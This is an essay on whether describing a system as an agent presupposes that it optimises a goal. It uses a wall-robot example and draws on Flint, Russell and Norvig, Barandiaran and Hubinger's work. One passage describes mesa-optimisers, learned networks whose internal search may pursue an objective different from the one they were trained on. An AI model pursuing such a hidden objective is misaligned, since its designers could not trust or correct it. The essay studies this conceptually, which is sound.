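# Whether describing something as an agent presupposes that it optimises a goal

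## What does it mean to look at something as an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Agents and Environments* includes a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples. An optimiser is a system that steers towards a goal or, more exactly, towards states that rank high by some criterion. The two words often appear together because the agents that interest researchers most, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, also have goals. People who write about agents disagree over whether an agent has to be an optimiser. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who assumes that a machine has a goal when they call it an agent will expect it to find another route when the usual one is blocked, and a machine that only follows a rule may not.

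In *beware over use of the agent model*, Alex Flint, who has written several essays on the limits of the agent idea, treats the agent model as one lens for studying the parts of the world, above all human beings, that exert an unusual amount of influence over the future. The model leaves out the physical details of the sensors, the actuators and the computer that runs the algorithm, and keeps a system that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. Flint thinks it is a good abstraction, but he worries that people who have only one lens cannot tell its features from those of the thing they are studying. "Agent frame" is a convenient name for this way of describing a system.

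Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* counts any physical thing as an agent if someone chooses to describe it by what it perceives and does. Almost anything can qualify under that definition. Wooldridge writes in *Intelligent Agents* that any control system, including a thermostat, can be viewed as an agent. In a textbook chapter also titled *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that even a pocket calculator could be described as choosing to display "4" after the input "2 + 2 =", but that this description would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, so the question in each case is whether it helps.

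### Observations, actions and histories

To look at something as an agent, one first draws a boundary between the agent and its environment. Two kinds of signal cross this boundary, with observations going into the agent and actions coming out.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) counts the boundary between an agent and its environment among the arbitrary commitments that anyone must make before attributing agency to a system. One can draw a robot's boundary around the whole machine, so that the wheels belong to the agent, or around the controller alone. Poole and Mackworth separate the controller, which receives percepts and issues commands, from the body, whose actuators turn the commands into movement. A command to travel due east at one metre per second may produce only roughly that speed and direction. If the boundary is around the controller, a slipping wheel is part of the environment.

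The notation is simple. Let O be the set of possible observations and A the set of possible actions, and let time run in steps. At each step the agent receives one observation and puts out one action. The *history* at step t is the record up to that point, including the latest observation:

h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

A *policy* is a function π from histories to actions, where π(h) is the action the agent takes after history h. More generally, π gives a probability for each action. The environment is also a function. It takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns the next observation, or a probability for each possible one. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines agents and environments this way, as does *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for agents that improve themselves. Authors differ over whether the first signal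 is an action or an observation, but this doesn't affect what follows.

Neither function specifies how its outputs are produced. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) allows an environment's inner workings to be arbitrarily complicated, since a designer can still think of it as a box that draws the next observation from a probability distribution. The agent can likewise be treated as a box that draws actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that swapping the sets A and O turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. By this definition alone, a corridor is as much an agent as the robot that drives along it.

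### The policy and the program that computes it

A policy specifies what an agent does in every possible situation, but not how the agent does it. Russell and Norvig draw this distinction between the "agent function", which is an abstract mathematical object, and the "agent program", which runs on a physical machine.

Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. A table with a row for every sequence of percepts can describe this behaviour, but the table grows the longer the machine runs. A three-line program produces the same behaviour and uses only the current percept, of which there are four. In principle one could build any agent as a table, but a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe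 contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Russell and Subramanian formally define how a program relates to a policy. At each step, the machine running the program takes the current internal state, which is the program's memory, and a new percept, and returns an updated internal state and an action. The program *implements* a policy if, for every possible sequence of percepts, it yields the actions that the policy prescribes. Many programs can implement the same policy, but there are also policies that no program on a given machine can implement, because the computation takes too long. Their example is a policy for tournament chess that always makes the move with the best expected result, taking the clock into account. They claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer could play this way.

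Abel, Precup and colleagues see no real difference between an agent and a policy. They lose little by this because their purpose is a general theory of learning, but the problem is greater when the subject is optimisation. Two machines might behave alike in every circumstance although only one of them contains anything that resembles a goal, and someone who equates an agent with its policy cannot express that difference.

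### Purely reactive agents

The simplest policies ignore the past. In the lecture slides *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Williams calls an agent *purely reactive* if it acts only on the present. One example is a thermostat, which turns the heating off if the temperature is right and on otherwise. Another is a robot that drives forward until it bumps into something, turns right, and starts again. An onlooker might say that this robot is exploring the room, although its program has only one condition and two responses.

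For a reactive agent, π(h) depends only on oₜ, the last entry in the history. This makes the table far smaller, but the agent must do the same thing whenever it receives the same observation. Russell and Norvig show how this can fail by removing the vacuum cleaner's location sensor, so that it perceives only "dirty" or "clean". If its rule for "clean" is to move left, and it starts in the left-hand square, it will try to move left for ever.

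*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) places reactive policies at the simplest level of action generation, again with a thermostat as the example. Such simple machines are useful for thinking about agents because one can write down everything they do.

### The wall robot

Flint's own example is a robot that moves forward until it hits a wall and then stops. To make it exact, put the robot in a corridor of five cells, 0 to 4, with a wall beyond cell 4. It has a bump sensor, which is on in cell 4 and off everywhere else. It has two actions, "forward" and "stay". Going forward takes it one cell further along, except in cell 4, where the wall holds it in place. The line between agent and environment runs round the controller, so the only observation is the reading of the sensor. The policy has two rows:

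| Bump sensor | Action |
|---|---|
| off | forward |
| on | stay |

Starting from cell 0, the robot runs like this:

| Step | Cell | Bump sensor | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | forward |
| 1 | 1 | off | forward |
| 2 | 2 | off | forward |
| 3 | 3 | off | forward |
| 4 | 4 | on | stay |
| 5 | 4 | on | stay |

Every later step repeats the last row. The history at step 4 is off, forward, off, forward, off, forward, off, forward, on. It doesn't include the cell numbers, because they belong to the environment and the agent never receives them. Cells 0 to 3 all give the same reading, so no reactive policy with this sensor could drive the robot out of cell 1 and halt it in cell 2.

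This robot has only four deterministic reactive policies, because each of the two readings can be paired with either of the two actions. The robot could always go forward, always stay, follow the table above, or follow the reverse of the table, in which case it would stay still in the open corridor and push forward when against the wall.

Even this small policy has many possible programs. An engineer could wire the sensor to the motor through a single logic gate that switches the motor off when the sensor is on. Or the robot could store its whole sequence of readings and look up the action in a table, which for a life of ten steps would have 2,046 rows. A third program might contain a map of the corridor and a score for each cell, with higher-numbered cells scoring more. At every step it would work out where each action leads, take the one with the higher score, and stay put if they tie.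 While the sensor is off, "forward" scores higher. Once the sensor is on, both actions leave the robot in cell 4, so the scores tie and it stays. All three programs compute the policy's two-row table. The logic gate and the lookup table each make the robot a *rule-follower*, an agent whose program goes from observations to actions without representing or comparing outcomes. The program with the map does compare outcomes, but nobody could tell this from the policy alone.

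A variant of the robot has a memory. Williams describes agents with state, in which a percept first updates an internal state and the internal state then determines the action. His example is a robot that counts how many steps it has spent against an object, so that it can back away if turning has not freed it. His counter returns to zero as soon as the robot is clear. The *latching* wall robot has a cruder memory, a single bit that starts at 0, changes to 1 the first time the bump sensor comes on, and never changes back:

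| Memory before | Bump sensor | Memory after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | forward |
| 0 | on | 1 | stay |
| 1 | off | 1 | stay |
| 1 | on | 1 | stay |

The latching robot's policy is to go forward if every reading so far has been "off" and to stay otherwise. This policy depends on past readings, so the robot is not purely reactive. Poole and Mackworth would call the robot's stored bit its belief state, but they use "belief" for anything an agent has stored, even a counter that marks its place in a list of instructions.

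In the corridor as described, the plain robot and the latching robot behave identically. Neither can move backwards, so once the sensor comes on it stays on, and the third row of the latching table never applies. Abel, Precup and colleagues call a history *realisable* if it can actually occur when the agent and the environment interact. The two robots agree on every realisable history, whichever cell they start from, but they are still different policies. The difference shows only if someone interferes. Suppose a person lifts the robot out of cell 4 and sets it down in cell 1, so that the sensor turns off. The plain robot drives three cells to the wall and stops again, while the latching robot stays in cell 1 for good.

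### Utility and reward

To specify whether it is good for the robot to reach the wall, we have to add a utility function or a reward function to the description so far. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history, with higher numbers for better ones. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, usually based on the current state and action, and we then add or average these numbers. If the wall robot gets a reward of 1 for every step with the bump sensor on and 0 for every other step, the six-step run above totals 2. If it instead gets −1 for each "forward", perhaps to save the battery, the same run totals −4. A robot that never leaves cell 0 does better than the wall robot under the battery reward but worse under the bump reward.

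An agent's behaviour stays the same whichever measure we judge it by. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with the vacuum cleaner, which does as well as any agent could if the measure is the number of clean squares at each step. If the measure also deducts a point for each movement, it does poorly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the problem the designer has to solve. They say that some designs represent it explicitly, but that this is by no means required. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) likewise lists goals as a separate component of its definition of intelligence, alongside agents and environments.

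One can trace the robot from cell 0 to the wall using the two-row table, without a utility function or a reward function. Still, the robot may seem to have a goal. Poole and Mackworth write in *Agents Situated in Environments* that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, even though it arguably does not know them. One could likewise say that the robot has a preference for reaching the wall embedded in it. Flint holds that one can view the robot as an agent without viewing it as optimising anything. If he is right, the claim that the robot pursues a goal needs evidence beyond the fact that it can be described as an agent. If he is wrong, anyone who draws the line between agent and environment and fills in the table has already granted the robot a goal, even if unintentionally.

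## Do the usual definitions of an agent require a goal?

Flint made his argument in a 2021 essay on the shortcomings of the agent frame. Using the frame means assuming only that a system runs some abstract algorithm, which may or may not be an optimisation algorithm. The wall robot's algorithm, for example, need not optimise anything. Whether to view an algorithm as an optimiser is therefore a separate question.

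He allows that the answer may be yes even for a machine with no goal in its program. A robot might run on a state machine, which is a list of internal states with rules for moving between them, and an observer might still describe it as pursuing a goal because that description is shorter. For example, a delivery robot might have four thousand rules that together bring it back to its charger every evening. "It goes home to charge" is much shorter than the rules and lets the observer predict much of what the robot will do. The wall robot's table has only two rows, so describing it as pursuing a goal saves almost nothing. In both cases, the observer settles what the observations and actions are before comparing the descriptions.

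The wall robot supports only half of Flint's claim. It shows that agency doesn't imply optimisation, because it is an agent that need not count as an optimiser. But Flint calls the two questions orthogonal, so there should also be optimisation without the agent frame. Natural selection is a plausible case, since it produces organisms well suited to their surroundings and biologists can explain it without specifying what it observes or how it acts. Someone might also object that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a utility function that the wall robot maximises. Flint can accept this, because his claim is about what a person has to assume to use the frame, not what descriptions they could add afterwards.

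### The fixed policy

Flint thinks the frame does presuppose a boundary between agent and environment, and a policy that stays the same while the environment changes. Most of the twelve pitfalls he lists in the essay come from the second assumption.

An agent with a fixed policy can still behave differently at different times. Poole and Mackworth describe a household program that buys toilet paper. It orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders a dozen if fewer than a dozen are in stock, and none if there are more. The same rule may lead it to buy at a given price in March but not in June, because the average has changed. The latching wall robot also follows a fixed table while its stored bit changes.

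The assumption excludes changes that bypass the observations, such as an engineer disconnecting the wall robot's motor or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in its program. Observers cannot detect such a change from a single run if they allow policies that depend on the whole history. The history grows with each step, so the robot never has the same history twice, and some policy will fit whatever it does. If the engineer disconnects the motor after two steps, the robot stops in cell 2, and its run fits the policy "go forward twice, then stay". Someone who uses that policy to predict a new run from cell 0 will wrongly expect the robot to move two cells, when it will not move at all.

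Flint says that the basic theorems of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, stop working without a fixed policy. He doesn't go through the proofs, but the way these methods score a policy shows the difficulty. Under the bump reward, the wall robot earns 2 over its six-step run. If the engineer disconnects the motor after two steps, the robot earns 0. The score of 2 is correct only if the robot keeps its policy to the end, so a method that ranks policies by such scores needs each policy to stay in place for the whole run.

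*Inverse* reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose an observer watches the wall robot and considers a reward for every "forward". If the reward function must stay the same throughout, the observer can reject this one, because the robot stops issuing "forward" once it reaches cell 4. If the reward function may change at every step, the observer can say that the robot was rewarded for moving for four steps and then for staying. Some changing reward function fits every possible run, so finding one doesn't explain the robot's behaviour. Flint suggests that the method might still work if the function could change only slowly. He adds that older methods of planning and control, and the rational actor of economics, also rely on a fixed policy.

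One could repair the frame by letting some observations and actions modify the policy. Flint replies that if every part of the policy can change, the theorems no longer apply. This objection seems too strong for ordinary learning. A program that adjusts itself after each step may still follow a fixed rule for adjusting, and the definition that Abel, Precup and colleagues use counts that whole rule as the policy. Their definition doesn't cover the engineer's work on the motor, because that work isn't a response to anything the robot has observed.

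Neither the boundary nor the fixed policy involves a goal. A two-row table satisfies the second assumption as well as any plan does.

### Agents and rational agents

The textbook definitions agree with Flint. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Poole and Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment, so their list of agents includes a lamp.

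Russell and Norvig introduce success only after defining an agent, when they ask what makes one good or bad. For every possible sequence of percepts, a *rational agent* selects an action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that sequence and its built-in knowledge. The measure scores sequences of environment states, and a designer typically chooses it.

All four reactive policies for the wall robot are agents by Russell and Norvig's definition, but only two are rational when scored by the bump reward over six steps from cell 0. The usual policy earns 2. Always going forward also earns 2, because the robot then pushes against the wall with its sensor on. Always staying and the reversed table both earn 0, because the robot never leaves cell 0 under either policy.

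Their definition of rationality does not require the agent to do any maximising itself. Their vacuum cleaner only follows a fixed rule, yet they count it as rational wherever no other agent has higher expected performance. A wall robot that runs on one logic gate can therefore be rational, even if the performance measure is recorded only in its designer's notes.

Economics and decision theory usually define a rational agent as one that has its own preferences over outcomes and chooses according to them. Without those preferences, the theory has nothing to describe. Someone who learned the word "agent" in these fields will naturally take it to imply a goal.

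### Definitions that include a goal

Many researchers in robotics and artificial life have also built the goal into the definition. In a paper on what makes something a genuine agent, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), collect definitions by Pattie Maes, Randall Beer, Tim Smithers, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, Stuart Kauffman, and Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker:

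| Definition | An agent is a system that … | Goal required? |
|---|---|---|
| Maes (1994) | tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment | yes |
| Beer (1995) | has a body and pursues internal or external goals through its own actions | yes |
| Smithers (1995) | can start and keep up an interaction with its environment as part of its normal functioning | not explicitly |
| Franklin and Graesser (1996) | senses and acts over time in pursuit of its own agenda | yes |
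| Kauffman (2000) | can act on its own behalf | by implication |
| Christensen and Hooker (2000) | interacts with its environment in a goal-directed way, under norms | yes |

Philosophers of action tend to require still more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes a very broad sense in which agency is nearly everywhere, because things that affect one another causally can be said to act on one another. Usually, though, philosophers mean the capacity to act intentionally. On what the entry calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, all other action derives from intentional action. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is something you did, but only because you meant to turn on the light. Acting intentionally is also closely connected with acting for a reason, and a reason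 typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. The wall robot has no such reasons, so on this conception it never acts.

Some philosophers reject this and hold that an agent can begin an action spontaneously, for no reason and without a prior intention, which would make action without a goal possible even for human beings. Others think the standard conception demands too much of simple creatures. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms. The philosopher Fermín Fulda argues that anyone who thinks agency presupposes cognition must treat bacteria either as mere automata or as full-blown thinkers, and he believes they are neither. He defines agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer.

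Some of these accounts of simple agents bring goals back in a weaker form. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, connects the simplest agency with standards that apply to an organism's behaviour whether or not the organism can represent them. Barandiaran and colleagues give the most detailed account of this kind.

### Agency as self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They hope this description is uncontroversial, and they derive three conditions from it.

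*Individuality* means that the system itself, not an observer, sets the boundary between itself and its environment. A living cell does this by continually producing its own membrane, but a gas in a container does not, because the container sets its boundary.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. The authors first consider whether they could measure this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses mostly the wind's. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look much the same for most of the way down. Their solution is to write the interaction as three equations:

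dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is in Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system alters p, a subset of those conditions, over some interval T. The diver's muscles change the situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and this change makes the dive an action. The paper acknowledges that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a change in p or as part of the ordinary interaction.

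*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet lacks normativity because it cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions, but they aren't actions because no norm of the person's own regulates them. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards the chemicals it feeds on meets all three conditions. Its norm arises because it will fall apart unless it keeps its metabolism going.

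The paper uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for such minimal cases, so by its definition an agent does require a goal. But the goal need not be represented anywhere, and the agent need not achieve the best possible result. The bacterium has to keep itself going, and it can do that well or badly.

The wall robot fails their test. Its designer decided where the robot ends and its environment begins, and if it halts in cell 2, that matters only to the designer. The version with the map also fails, although it compares outcomes. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which merely optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. Their definition therefore requires a goal but does not count a textbook optimiser as an agent.

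This makes the definition awkward for anyone who studies machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that artificial systems fall short of even minimal agency by this definition. The definition does leave room for agents that aren't alive, and it isn't meant to fit every legitimate use of the word.

### Does Flint win by definition?

Because "agent" has many definitions, a critic can say that Flint's conclusion follows from the one he chose. If an agent is only something with inputs and outputs, it need not optimise. Under Maes's definition, the wall robot either has goals or is not an agent.

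Flint's defenders can reply that the thin definition is the one used in the mathematics. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the environment depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The model usually includes a reward function, but the reward is part of the problem the agent faces. A policy that gets no reward is still a policy, and a learning method must handle bad policies because it usually starts with one. Some formal definitions do include a goal or something like it. Laurent Orseau and colleagues contrast agents with mechanical "devices", and Zachary Kenton and colleagues require that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. These definitions go beyond the exchange of observations and actions.

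Barandiaran and colleagues object more convincingly that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "perception" and "action" without explaining them. If acting already means doing something for a purpose, then Russell and Norvig's definition includes a goal, because it says that an agent acts. The formal definition avoids this by treating observations and actions as mere sets of signals, but it then hardly distinguishes agents from anything else, and the corridor is as much an agent as the robot.

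This limits what Flint has shown, though he can accept it because he treats the agent model only as a lens. His main example of something to study through that lens is human beings, who plainly have goals. Many of the things people choose to describe as agents may well be optimisers, but only drawing a system's boundary and writing down its policy does not assume that the system is one.

### Defining agents by what predicts them

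In 2019, Vojta Kovarik proposed asking whether an agent-like model predicts a thing's behaviour instead of whether the thing is an agent. He generalises anthropomorphism, in which people predict an animal or a machine by imagining it as a human with odd aims. One can replace the human with any *architecture*, a model with adjustable parameters that receives inputs, produces outputs and perhaps keeps an internal state. One fits the model to the thing and measures its error by the expected Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities it gave and what happened. A thing behaves like an agent to an observer if an architecture that the observer finds agent-like predicts it accurately.

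A model with cell 4 as its goal and the two-row table both predict the wall robot's run without error, so the robot behaves both like an agent and like a non-agent. Kovarik thinks this overlap causes most of the confusion about agency.

Flint objects that the proposal only shifts the problem, because someone still has to decide which architectures are agent-like. Kovarik leaves that decision to the observer. His examples of agent-like architectures are a game-playing search with a utility function, a classical AI design with a utility function and a model of the world, and a human with goals. He classes look-up tables and hard-coded sequences of actions as not agent-like. His choice of examples therefore reintroduces the goal, and anyone who shared Poole and Mackworth's broader view of agents could choose different examples and get different answers.

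Kovarik also separates agent-like behaviour from agent-like structure. A program trained by reinforcement learning may behave as if it had a goal, yet work like a large look-up table once training has ended. Unlike Kovarik, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent by its internal architecture. Under such a definition, one of two wall robots with the same policy could be an agent while the other is not.

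### Which part of the dispute is verbal

Perhaps the definitions disagree because they describe different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises several kinds of agency and treats the standard theory as an account of one central kind. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) separates "agentic" systems, such as programs built on language models, from "agential" ones, which produce themselves and so far are all biological. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page on a personal wiki, lists agent, optimiser and expected utility maximiser as separate terms. It includes more than a dozen tests for telling such terms apart, along with awkward cases such as a bottle cap and a thermostat.

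A more radical view is that agency is not a natural kind (a category that reflects a division in the world and not just our interests). One can model this view on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, which holds that once we know all the facts about a person's physical and mental continuity, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person. Likewise, once we know how a system gathers information, maintains itself and selects its actions, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent. Our strong impression that there is one may come from the way we explain behaviour. The encyclopedia cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel as evidence that people readily explain even the movements of animated objects by beliefs and desires.

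Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, disagrees, and argues that agents bring a distinct form of causation into nature, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. The sceptic's argument could also rule out species as a category. One might say that a category is justified by its usefulness in science, and that agency is about as useful as many other categories in biology.

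We can test how much of this disagreement is verbal by describing the wall robot without the word "agent". Flint, Maes and Barandiaran could all accept that the robot has a two-row policy, that the version with one logic gate doesn't compare outcomes, and that the robot does nothing to keep itself in existence. They would still disagree mostly about whether to call it an agent, which is a choice of words.

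Other disagreements remain after the ban. One is about what goals are. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a norm can belong to a system whether or not anyone is watching, while Kovarik's test always needs an observer. There are also factual questions. No definition can settle whether a given system will keep the same policy tomorrow, or whether it will find another way when something blocks its usual one. Poole and Mackworth's household program is an agent by their definition, but this doesn't tell us whether it will try a second shop when the first runs out of toilet paper. To find out, we would have to read its rules or see what it does when that happens.

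## What makes a system an optimiser, and is the wall robot one?

One can look for optimisation in a machine's program or in what the machine brings about. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, as the wall robot shows. It runs on one logic gate and never compares one outcome with another, yet it ends up at the wall wherever someone puts it down in the corridor.

### Searching for the best option

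*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings. On this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. A planning program fits, because it compares plans and picks a good one. So does the learning algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible settings of the network and keeps improving them. The trained network usually doesn't fit. For example, a network that labels photographs was produced by optimisation but doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph.

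They wanted this definition because they worried that training might produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*, and that the search might have a different objective from the one the programmers used in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that seems to be looking for doors may be looking for red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then skilfully find red objects rather than the doors.

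Neither the wall robot with one logic gate nor the one with a lookup table is an optimiser by this definition. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimiser. The program with the map does qualify, because it compares the scores its two actions lead to. It searches only two options, but the definition sets no minimum, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

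Robots with the same policy can therefore differ in whether they count as optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues intend this, since they hold that being an optimiser depends on the algorithm a system runs and not on its input-output behaviour. This makes the definition hard to apply, because it requires examining a system's internals, and researchers still have trouble telling what algorithm a large neural network runs. The paper also assumes that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, though it acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

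### The bottle cap and the liver

Defining an optimiser by its effects alone, without examining its internal workings, seems to include too much. On such a definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably, but it is only a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it. Filan concedes that the definition could exclude the cap by also requiring an optimiser to be hard to describe in simpler terms. His second example is therefore his liver, which is a complicated organ. Without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

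The wall robot passes this test for the bump reward. Over six steps from cell 0 it earns 2, while a robot that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to move earns only 0.25 on average, the sum of its 1 in 16 chance of being at the wall at step 4 and its 3 in 16 chance at step 5. But a robot whose motor is jammed on also earns 2.

The test can also fail in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows from thought experiments about moral responsibility in which someone freely does something that would have happened anyway. To build such a case from the wall robot, suppose an engineer stands beside the corridor, ready to carry the robot to cell 4 at its usual pace if its controller fails. The robot with the map works out its best action at every step, but its reward is no higher than if the controller had failed.

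Filan thinks a better definition has to refer to the details of the algorithm, because someone who has trained a controller would like to learn from its source code, before running it, whether it contains an optimiser. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that nobody had produced such a definition as far as he knew.

One reader of the essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing equipment and tries to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap also stays on, but in far fewer circumstances. An observer could detect this difference by interfering with both caps, without knowing how either works.

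### Convergence on a target

Flint had built a definition on a similar idea a year before he wrote about the wall robot. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It must also keep moving towards the same targets when something disturbs it on the way.

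Flint's opening example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, later adjustments bring it back down and the final answer is the same. Few programs would still give the right answer after a change like this. The code Flint prints doesn't work from every starting point, though he says it does. The size of each adjustment depends on the slope of the function, and at 100 the slope is so steep that the next estimate is about −3,900 and the one after that is much further from the answer. So the program's basin, the set of starting points from which it reaches the answer, has limits, as Flint says all basins do.

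A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and will do so again if someone nudges it. Flint compares it with a ball tended by a robot, which can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The ball with the robot is the stronger optimising system because it can cope with more kinds of disturbance, and Flint regards the difference as one of degree. An answer in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* takes the same view. It contrasts a raw language model, which does something quite different when its prompt changes, with AlphaGo, which always tries to win at Go.

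Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The bottle cap doesn't qualify because water already in the bottle merely stays there, and water outside doesn't go back in. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver in particular is doing the optimising. A person trying to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and the liver is one of the many parts this system needs.

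We have to apply the definition to the wall robot and its corridor together. This system has five configurations, one for each cell. The target is cell 4, and the robot reaches it from every other cell, in four steps from cell 0 and one from cell 3. If someone lifts the robot back to cell 1, it returns to cell 4. The system therefore meets the definition, at least for disturbances that move the robot along the corridor, though it can't recover if someone tips the robot on its side.

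The robot converges whether it uses the gate, the lookup table or the map. A robot that always goes forward also converges, and it doesn't need a sensor. A robot that always stays, or that uses the reversed table, does not converge, because it remains in the cell where it starts. Convergence depends on the corridor as well as the policy. If the corridor were a ring, with cell 4 leading back to cell 0 and no wall to trigger the sensor, the ordinary robot would drive round for ever.

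The latching robot is more complicated because its stored bit is part of the configuration. Five cells and two values of the bit make ten configurations. If the bit starts at 0, the robot ends up in cell 4 with the bit at 1, whichever cell it starts in. Its basin of attraction therefore contains six configurations: the five with the bit at 0, and its resting place at the wall. The robot recovers if someone moves it back before it has touched the wall, but lifting it off the wall takes it outside the basin, and it does not recover. Flint says that an optimising system "dies" when this happens.

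Flint also asks how easily one could give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust, which he calls *retargetability*. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different place, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The wall robot's retargetability does depend on its program. Suppose the version with the map also had a sensor that detected which cell it was in, and each cell's score was its number. Changing the score of cell 2 from 2 to 10 would make the robot drive from cell 0 to cell 2 and halt. The version with one logic gate has no such score to change. Flint suggests that changes of this kind may point to something like the concept of an agent.

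### Flint's robot and Flint's definition

In 2021 Flint gave the robot as an example of something we need not view as optimising anything. But the ordinary wall robot and its corridor are an optimising system under the definition he gave in 2020. He doesn't discuss this conflict in the passage on the robot.

He might have had a different robot in mind. He says only that it stops at the wall, which could mean that it switches itself off for good, like the latching robot. But the latching robot still converges on the wall from any starting cell and recovers from anything that happens on the way, so this helps only a little.

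A better explanation is that the two essays are about different things. In 2021 Flint asked whether the algorithm inside the robot is an optimisation algorithm. A two-row table isn't one, because it doesn't improve an estimate or compare alternatives. In 2020 he considered the robot and the corridor as one physical system, and he wanted to replace the question of which part is the optimiser. A system can converge even if no part of it runs an optimisation algorithm, as the ball in the valley does.

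One might also say that the robot does optimise, but in an uninteresting way. *Defining optimization* lists "attractors as boring optimization" among the hard cases for any definition. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system settles into. Most definitions will treat any movement into an attractor as optimisation, although most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

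Whichever explanation is right, the robot is an awkward example for Flint, because anyone who accepts his earlier definition can reply that it does optimise. A robot with a fixed rule to stay where it is would have been a better example. It would still have a sensor, a motor and a two-row policy, so it would fit the agent frame as well as the original does, but it wouldn't search or converge on anything.

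### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much optimisation has taken place. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from a ranking of all the states that could have come about. One counts the states that rank at least as high as the actual outcome, divides this by the total number of states, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. If there are N states and n of them are at least as good as the outcome, then

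optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes, which comes to log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Each extra bit means the outcome falls in a target half as large.

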